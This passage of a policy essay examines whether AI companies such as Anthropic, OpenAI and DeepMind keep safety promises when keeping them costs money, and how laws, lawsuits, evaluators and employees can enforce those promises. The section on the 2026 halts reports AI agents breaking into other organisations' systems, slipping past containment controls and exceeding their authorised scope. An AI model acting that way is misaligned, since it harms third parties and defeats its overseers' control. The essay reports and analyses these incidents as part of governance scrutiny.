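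On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the ruling changes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

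If the ruling stands, similar promises will cost other AI companies more to keep. A company could lose defence work just because it builds a limit into its model and honestly tells the government that it will enforce that limit.

#### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told investors that keeping the bans had cost it revenue, but the published accounts of its prospectus give no figure. The company warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. If that refers to 2025, when revenue was nearly $4.6bn, the contracts brought in less than $46m. The journalist Andrew Moran reports revenue of $33.2bn for the first nine months of 2026, and 1% of that would be $332m.

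These sums leave out commercial customers who might avoid a company in a dispute with the government. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that customers could delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. In March 2026, Anthropic's executives told the California court that the government's actions could cut that year's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, because it was asking the judge for urgent help, and its revenue kept growing very quickly. But the estimate shows that Anthropic expected a serious loss and still didn't give in.

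Anthropic also kept both bans for months. Amodei had dinner with Trump in late September, which would have been a good moment to offer a compromise, but the bans were still in the prospectus in November. However, they are narrower than they may sound. The founders say in the same document that Anthropic already helps the American government with intelligence collection.

Refusing also had advantages for Anthropic. A model that killed civilians by mistake could have hurt the company far more than losing a contract. Within days of the dispute, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But Anthropic could not count on this goodwill when it refused, and the threats it faced were explicit. It also had an easier option, as OpenAI showed by reaching its own agreement with the Pentagon within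 hours. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses while saying that its contract kept similar limits. A purely self-interested company would probably have looked for a similar compromise.

Anthropic could lose more money by enforcing its rules against ordinary customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn, at least five times what it could have earned from government agencies. Some of the violations may have had nothing to do with safety. But Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates, so it has a financial reason to investigate slowly. If the percentage fell while Anthropic looked just as hard for violations,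 that would be good evidence that it enforces its rules even without outside scrutiny.

### The halts of 2026

During tests and training in 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems, or slipped past controls meant to contain them. Both companies stopped some of their work in response:

| What stopped | What is known about its end | What followed |
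|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks in August | OpenAI restarted its largest planned run, which it had held back for longer, on 28 August | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Other training, testing and use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools, in late September | OpenAI set no date and said it would resume training once it was confident in extra safeguards | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October |
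| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments, over the summer | The training pause lasted several weeks | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |

OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic describes its own halts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published the day before it released Fable 5.1.

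These halts must have cost something, because they delayed work on future models and used staff time, but the direct loss was probably modest, since both companies kept selling their existing models. OpenAI earned about $10bn in the third quarter, or roughly $770m a week. If the August pause delayed a new model that would have raised sales by 10%, the two weeks cost about $150m. Astra already existed when OpenAI announced the pause, so even that estimate may be too high.

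Halting after an accident is weak evidence that a company thinks long term. An airline that grounds its planes after a crash may care about passengers, but it also wants to avoid a second crash, lawsuits and new regulations. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incentives. Their agents had harmed or endangered other organisations, regulators were asking questions, and another break-in caused by a fault they already knew about would have been much harder to defend.

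In September, OpenAI stopped the training run in which an agent had slipped past its controls, then paused similar work on its other top models. The breadth of this halt is a little more informative, because a company that just wanted to look responsible might have stopped only the faulty run. But OpenAI couldn't rule out the same fault in its other runs, so a broad halt was also sensible self-protection.

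OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra went further, because it gave up a planned product. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Los Angeles Times also attributes the decision to poor results in safety evaluations. But OpenAI may have had other reasons too, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and the company was under intense public scrutiny. The delay may also be short, because Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2 by late October. If OpenAI releases that model soon, it will have lost weeks or months of sales rather than a whole generation of its technology.

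Precautions are more revealing when no scandal has forced them. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Better protection could stop criminals or hostile governments from obtaining a dangerous model. It could also keep Anthropic's most valuable property from its competitors, so a company that thought only about profit might have accepted the same delay.

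We would learn more from a halt that continued after public attention faded, or from one where the company found a danger that outsiders didn't know about. Outsiders would need to see the company's internal records to recognise some of those cases.

### Models held back by choice

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) links this caution to the company's wish not to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the world's best-known AI company. A 2024 *Time* profile of Anthropic suggested that holding Claude back may have cost the company billions of dollars.

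There is good evidence that Anthropic had a working chatbot at the time. In April 2022 its researchers published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, which describes training a conversational model with human feedback, much as OpenAI later did with ChatGPT. Anthropic had also just raised $580m, so it had the money to try releasing one.

But Anthropic had only a research prototype. It was a small laboratory with no customers, and it would have needed far more computing power and staff to serve millions of people. Google had also hesitated, keeping its chatbot LaMDA from general release. Most importantly, hardly anyone knew how valuable an early release would be. Even OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a modest research preview and was surprised by its success. Anthropic may therefore have given up billions of dollars without knowing it, which shows less commitment than knowingly accepting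 such a loss.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had shown how large the market was. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's stated reason, because holding Claude back could no longer prevent a race that had already begun. It is also consistent with a company simply wanting to make money from chatbots. The episode is reasonable evidence that Anthropic was cautious in 2022, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would stay cautious if it knew how much revenue it would lose.

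By 2026 Anthropic had paying customers for its other models, so it knew much better what it was giving up when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of cyber defence partners. It offered those partners up to $100m of free use. They got access in April, and Anthropic waited about two more months to release Mythos-class models generally, while rivals were catching up. In February it had rewritten its promise to pause, and its policy no longer required the delay, so Anthropic was showing restraint rather than keeping a specific promise.

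Anthropic may have delayed partly because it was short of chips, wanted publicity or feared being blamed for a wave of cyberattacks. These reasons make the decision less impressive, but they don't fully explain why the company gave up much of its lead. It could have sold a small amount of access to the highest bidders instead of giving so much to defenders.

Anthropic was less willing to withhold its models when the government required it. In June the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Fortune reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restrictions, which the department later lifted. Its objection shows that Anthropic wanted to decide for itself when caution justified withholding a model, though it may have been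 right that its safeguards were good enough by then.

### AlphaFold

Companies can also give up income by making something useful free. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, which helps researchers understand diseases and design drugs. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a database of about 350,000 predicted structures, free to companies as well as universities. A year later they expanded it to more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein.

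DeepMind could probably have charged drug companies for access to AlphaFold, although nobody can say how much they would have paid. Academic researchers led by David Baker released a free competitor, RoseTTAFold, the same month, which reduced what DeepMind could have earned. DeepMind also gained prestige that helped it recruit scientists, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Still, DeepMind didn't need to predict 200 million structures to win a prize, and it has kept the database free for years.

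DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs. By then its parent company, Alphabet, had set up a drug discovery business, Isomorphic Labs. In January 2024 Isomorphic announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5m upfront and could eventually be worth nearly $3bn. When DeepMind published the AlphaFold 3 paper that May, it withheld the code. Researchers could use a website for non-commercial work, but DeepMind limited how many predictions they could make each day and which drug-like molecules they could study.

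More than 1,000 people signed a letter objecting that other scientists couldn't properly check or build on the work. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024, for non-commercial use only. Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind executive, said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to discover drugs commercially.

DeepMind hadn't promised to make AlphaFold 3 as open as the earlier version, so it didn't break its word. But the comparison suggests that its generosity depended on its commercial interests, since it gave away a great deal before it had a drug business to protect and much less afterward. Many scientists still benefited from both versions, even though AlphaFold 3 was more restricted.

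### IBM and facial recognition

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. He said IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling and violations of basic human rights.

IBM lost little by leaving facial recognition. The business was a tiny part of a company with more than $70bn in annual revenue, and the product had a poor reputation. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, had found that IBM's system misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women about 35% of the time. A self-interested company might well have dropped a small, embarrassing product when doing so would win it praise.

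IBM's 2020 commitment became harder to defend in 2023, when The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that the British government had awarded the company a contract worth about $70m to develop a biometric system for police and immigration officials, including a facial matching function. IBM replied that it was still keeping the commitment because the system wasn't general-purpose and wouldn't support mass surveillance.

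The wording of the promise supports IBM's defence, because Krishna had ruled out "general-purpose" facial recognition, not every kind. Matching a suspect's photograph against a police database is different from scanning everyone who walks down a street. The qualification let IBM accept police work later without formally breaking its promise. But police use was at the centre of the 2020 debate, and many people who praised IBM's decision would have been surprised to learn that it left room for this contract. The money came to only about 0.1% of IBM's revenue in 2023, so the company could easily have turned it down.

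### The cases compared

| Case | Was there a measurable cost? | Did the company hold on once it knew the cost? | Does self-interest explain it equally well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps its two bans (2026) | Yes, though it gave investors no total | Yes, through November 2026 | Probably not, since OpenAI found a compromise |
| OpenAI halts some training (2026) | Probably, but it gave no figure | For two weeks in August, and with no end date in September | Yes |
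| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Probably some lost sales | Yes, though a successor may soon replace it | Largely, since customers want reliable agents |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some training (2026) | Probably, but it gave no figure | For several weeks, at least for training | Yes |
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude (2022) | Only in hindsight | No, it released Claude within four months of ChatGPT | Partly, since it had no product ready to sell |
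| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Yes, part of its lead and up to $100m of free use | Yes, for about two months | Partly, given scarce chips and the risk of blame |
| DeepMind gives away AlphaFold's database (2021) | Lost sales that are hard to estimate | Yes for the database, but it restricted AlphaFold 3 | Partly, given the prestige and a free competitor |
| IBM leaves general-purpose facial recognition (2020) | Very little | Disputed, because of its British contract | Yes |

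## What can hold a company to its promises from outside?

In most of these cases the company decided for itself how long to hold back, so it could also have changed its mind. Regulators, investors, employees and rivals can sometimes make that harder. The main test of their pressure is whether it still works once a company no longer wants to keep its word.

### Safety frameworks with the force of law

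California turned some voluntary promises into legal duties in January 2026, when the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with over $500m in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1bn of damage. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1m per violation.

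However, each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that fails a certain test, and the company's newest model fails. The company can delete the rule and release the model without breaking the law. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, but the law doesn't say how good the justification must be. The company couldn't easily hide what it had done, because it must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model and must not make materially false statements about its compliance.

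The fine is also small. The maximum is $1m per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. In the earlier example of a firm facing a $5bn pause, a penalty had to add over $4bn to the cost of breaking the pledge. That would take more than 4,000 violations at the maximum fine. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10m before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone, so OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face attack, but only under a separate clause on models that deceive their developers.

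SB 53 covers a company's other promises only if the company puts them in its framework. The law wouldn't have stopped Google from deleting its weapons pledge or made OpenAI give its safety team the promised chips. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so it could keep rewriting its promise to pause as it liked.

An early test of the law came in February 2026. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards against misbehaving models once a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached that level, without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested the model couldn't do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated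 California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating, and it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 since. Vague wording can therefore help a company even when its framework is legally binding.

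New York and Illinois have passed similar laws:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
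| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York originally set its fines at $10m and $30m (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). But it also gave a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might not need another law to limit how companies change their frameworks.

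Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that companies must publish redacted summaries of the audits and give the full reports to the state. An auditor could find a breach that no other outsider would have noticed. But the audits check compliance, so a company could weaken its rules, follow the weaker version, and still pass. The company also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again the following year.

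### Lawsuits over false statements

Older laws against deception can cover promises that never appeared in a safety framework. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, partly under one such law, alleging that the company's assurances about safety and security are deceptive, the Associated Press reports. A judge can order changes under that law, which is more useful than a $1m fine if a company would rather pay than comply. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed that June, also includes claims of deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026)).

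Fines for deception can be large too. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading message as a violation. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302m against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of surgical mesh.

Investors can also sue a listed company over false statements. Their claim is strongest if the statement appeared in the prospectus, because the company is liable for a material error there even if nobody meant to deceive. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. Suppose the prospectus had misdescribed its safety practices, and the share price fell to $60 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5bn in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Moran reports that the shares opened at $111.50. Because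 losses under this rule are measured from the offer price, someone who paid that much couldn't use it to recover the first $28.50 of a fall.

For most statements after the listing, investors must also show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which is difficult but possible. After the first of two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it had already identified a safety problem in the flight-control system. In 2022 it paid $200m to settle the American securities regulator's charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying them. No investor appears to have won a similar case over an AI company's safety work.

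Investor lawsuits protect people who lost money on shares, so they do nothing about a dangerous release that raises the share price. When investors win, the company pays, which mostly means that its current shareholders compensate other shareholders. People harmed by the model have to sue separately.

Securities law can also discourage companies from making useful promises, because a cautious lawyer will tell them to make few promises and keep them vague. "We test every model for biological risks every three months" becomes false after one late test, while "we test our models as appropriate" is almost impossible to disprove. Investors sued Goldman Sachs in 2010 over assurances such as that it put its clients' interests first, and in 2023 an appeals court ended their class action, largely because the statements were generic. The US Supreme Court also ruled in 2024 that investors can't sue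 under the main anti-fraud rule when a company merely stays silent, only when an omission makes its statements misleading.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to pay for safety, which a desire to avoid lawsuits would partly explain. State AI laws limit how far fear of lawsuits can keep companies quiet, because they require large developers to publish a framework even if their lawyers would prefer silence. Those laws and securities law work better together, since securities law punishes a company for falsely describing the safety rules that state law makes it disclose.

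### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, the outside experts in the first step of Amodei's plan. An evaluator with an employee's access could check whether a training run had really stopped, or whether managers had ignored a failed test. No embedded evaluator appears to have published findings yet. The closest example is an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published in August with OpenAI's cooperation.

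Companies that invite outside evaluators in can also end their access. The evaluators' power therefore depends on details such as who pays them, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company must explain publicly why it ended their access. An evaluator who warns the state about a danger also may not have the protection an employee would, because California's lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower rules.

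Similarly, American bank examiners have long worked full-time inside the largest banks, which can't send them away. Even that isn't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. An AI evaluator with no power to order anything would depend on the company's directors, the public or a regulator to act on a warning.

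The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and carries no penalty. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "statement of principles" that commits their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The statement also covers an outside auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored the accord would risk only embarrassment and President Trump's displeasure. Since Trump opposes a slowdown, he may not object if a company ignores it to release a model sooner. But a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might be sued for deception.

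### Employees

Employees often know about a broken promise before any regulator does, and they can act without the company's permission. Thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, and Google dropped the contract. In 2026, AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Managers who want to slow down can use a letter like this as evidence that staff would support them, but it doesn't oblige a reluctant company to do anything. The signatories put much more pressure on an employer that believes they will leave.

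Leaving can be expensive. If Anthropic's current staff held all the stock options behind the earlier figure of $147bn, they would have an average of about $28m each before the cost of exercising them. Someone who resigns usually loses the part that hasn't vested. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also let it cancel vested shares if a former employee refused to promise in writing not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7m. After journalists exposed the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

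SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a later punishment, the company has to prove that it would have punished them anyway. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports and share them with directors every quarter. At Anthropic, these reports could give the directors chosen by the trust information that doesn't depend on the founders.

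SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on a product team who discovers a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone for telling a journalist about a danger.

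Employee pressure can also work against the mission, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. A company that wanted to break a safety promise could tell its staff, perhaps truthfully, that keeping the promise would make their shares worth less.

### Shareholders and pension funds

New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's public pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay its stock market listing, but the company went ahead. Before a listing, a fund's main power is to refuse to buy shares, and one fund's refusal wouldn't have hurt Anthropic much. A $500m purchase, for example, would have been only 0.6% of the $81.3bn the company raised.

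A pension fund still has better reasons to want caution than most shareholders do, because its investments are spread across almost the whole economy. Suppose a fund holds $300bn of investments, including $3bn of Anthropic's shares. A risky release that raises the value of those shares by 10% earns the fund $300m. A disaster that cuts the value of its other investments by 5% costs it nearly $15bn. The fund should oppose the release if it adds more than about two percentage points to the chance of such a disaster, even if the fund's managers care only about their members' pensions.

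Small shareholders have occasionally defeated a company's managers. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, argued that the board was unprepared for a shift away from fossil fuels. Larger investors agreed, and the firm won three board seats. That can't happen at Anthropic while the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes.

A vote that can't succeed may still embarrass the founders. If a proposal to publish the trust agreement got 40% of all votes while the founders opposed it, about 80% of the other shareholders' votes would have supported it. Delaware law also lets shareholders with a proper reason inspect certain records, including board minutes. These could show that directors had ignored a warning, which would help shareholders sue over the company's oversight or its public benefit duties.

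### An agreement to slow down together

An agreement among rivals could remove much of the cost of keeping a safety promise. Suppose a company that delays its next model by three months loses $2bn of sales to a rival. If both companies delay, customers have no better model to switch to, and each company loses perhaps $200m in sales that customers postpone or cancel.

Each company could then gain about $2bn by secretly breaking the agreement. If it had a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $8bn to deter it. If embedded evaluators raised that chance to 80%, a penalty of just over $2.5bn would be enough, so they could make a joint slowdown much easier to enforce. But they would find it hard to check whether a company was training a model on chips that usually serve customers, or improving its methods in small experiments so that it could train quickly once the pause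 ended.

American competition law is the other obstacle. Courts usually treat an agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding because cheap work could make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled against them because it is up to Congress to decide whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry. AI companies that agreed privately to delay their models could face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

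This strictness has a good reason. In 1969 the American government sued the large carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, which kept cleaner cars off the road. AI companies could misuse an agreement in the same way, for example by holding back a safer product or agreeing on standards that a new competitor couldn't afford to meet.

Companies have safer ways to cooperate. They can share research on safety tests with little legal risk and lobby together for a law that slows everyone down. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had suggested using against Anthropic, also lets the government approve voluntary agreements and shield companies from antitrust lawsuits for following them. But the current government opposes a slowdown.

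No leading AI companies are publicly known to have agreed on a joint slowdown. Biologists did something comparable in 1974, when leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Scientists largely observed the pause until the following year, when they agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar in California. They had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and public funders could support the precautions by refusing to pay for unsafe work.

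### Which pressures still work on an unwilling company?

This ranking puts first the mechanisms that a company would find hardest to escape after it had decided to break a promise:

| Rank | Mechanism | How could the company escape? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawsuits over false statements | By promising less, or by admitting the change before anyone relies on the old promise |
| 2 | Employees who resign or report the company | By persuading them that keeping the promise would cost them money |
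| 3 | State AI laws | By lowering its own rules first, or by paying the fine |
| 4 | Minority shareholders | By outvoting them, if the founders have control |
| 5 | Embedded evaluators and the White House accord | By ending the evaluators' access or ignoring the accord |
| 6 | Agreement among rivals | By refusing to join, or by cheating where nobody can check |

Employees rank second because they have a lot of power, though they don't reliably use it to protect the mission. An agreement among rivals ranks last because none exists, but it would move near the top if a government enforced it. The state laws would rank higher with bigger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue in the previous year. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $138m based on its 2025 revenue, or about $2bn based on a full year of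 revenue at its third-quarter pace.

### Should regulation replace the promises?

Many people think governments should stop relying on companies' promises. A law applies to both careful and careless companies, so obeying it doesn't put a company at a disadvantage against domestic rivals, and a company's board can't rewrite the law when complying becomes expensive. In September 2026, attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

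A common objection to regulation is that rules lag behind the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report co-written with researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules and governments that wait may leave people exposed. The report supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims and collects evidence for later laws. One of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which readers may want to consider when judging the report's reliance on companies.

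Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits don't start until 2028. That delay of about 18 months is as long as the extra time Amodei hopes to gain from a slowdown. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, and the state has told its technology department to review that definition every year in case it becomes outdated.

But the risk of outdated rules is mainly an argument against writing technical details into law. A legislature can require 21 days' notice before a company weakens its framework, and bar it from applying a weaker rule to a model that has already failed the old one, without knowing which biological test will be best in 2028. It could also set fines as a share of revenue and give evaluators a legal right to stay. These rules would let companies choose their safeguards but make it much harder to drop one when it became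 inconvenient.

The state laws could also disappear before anyone strengthens them. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order can't repeal a state's law by itself, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls it "absurd" for the federal government to leave AI unregulated while telling states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. But if Congress adopted it unchanged and barred states from going further, companies everywhere could still lower their own rules first, and Illinois might lose its audits before any took place.
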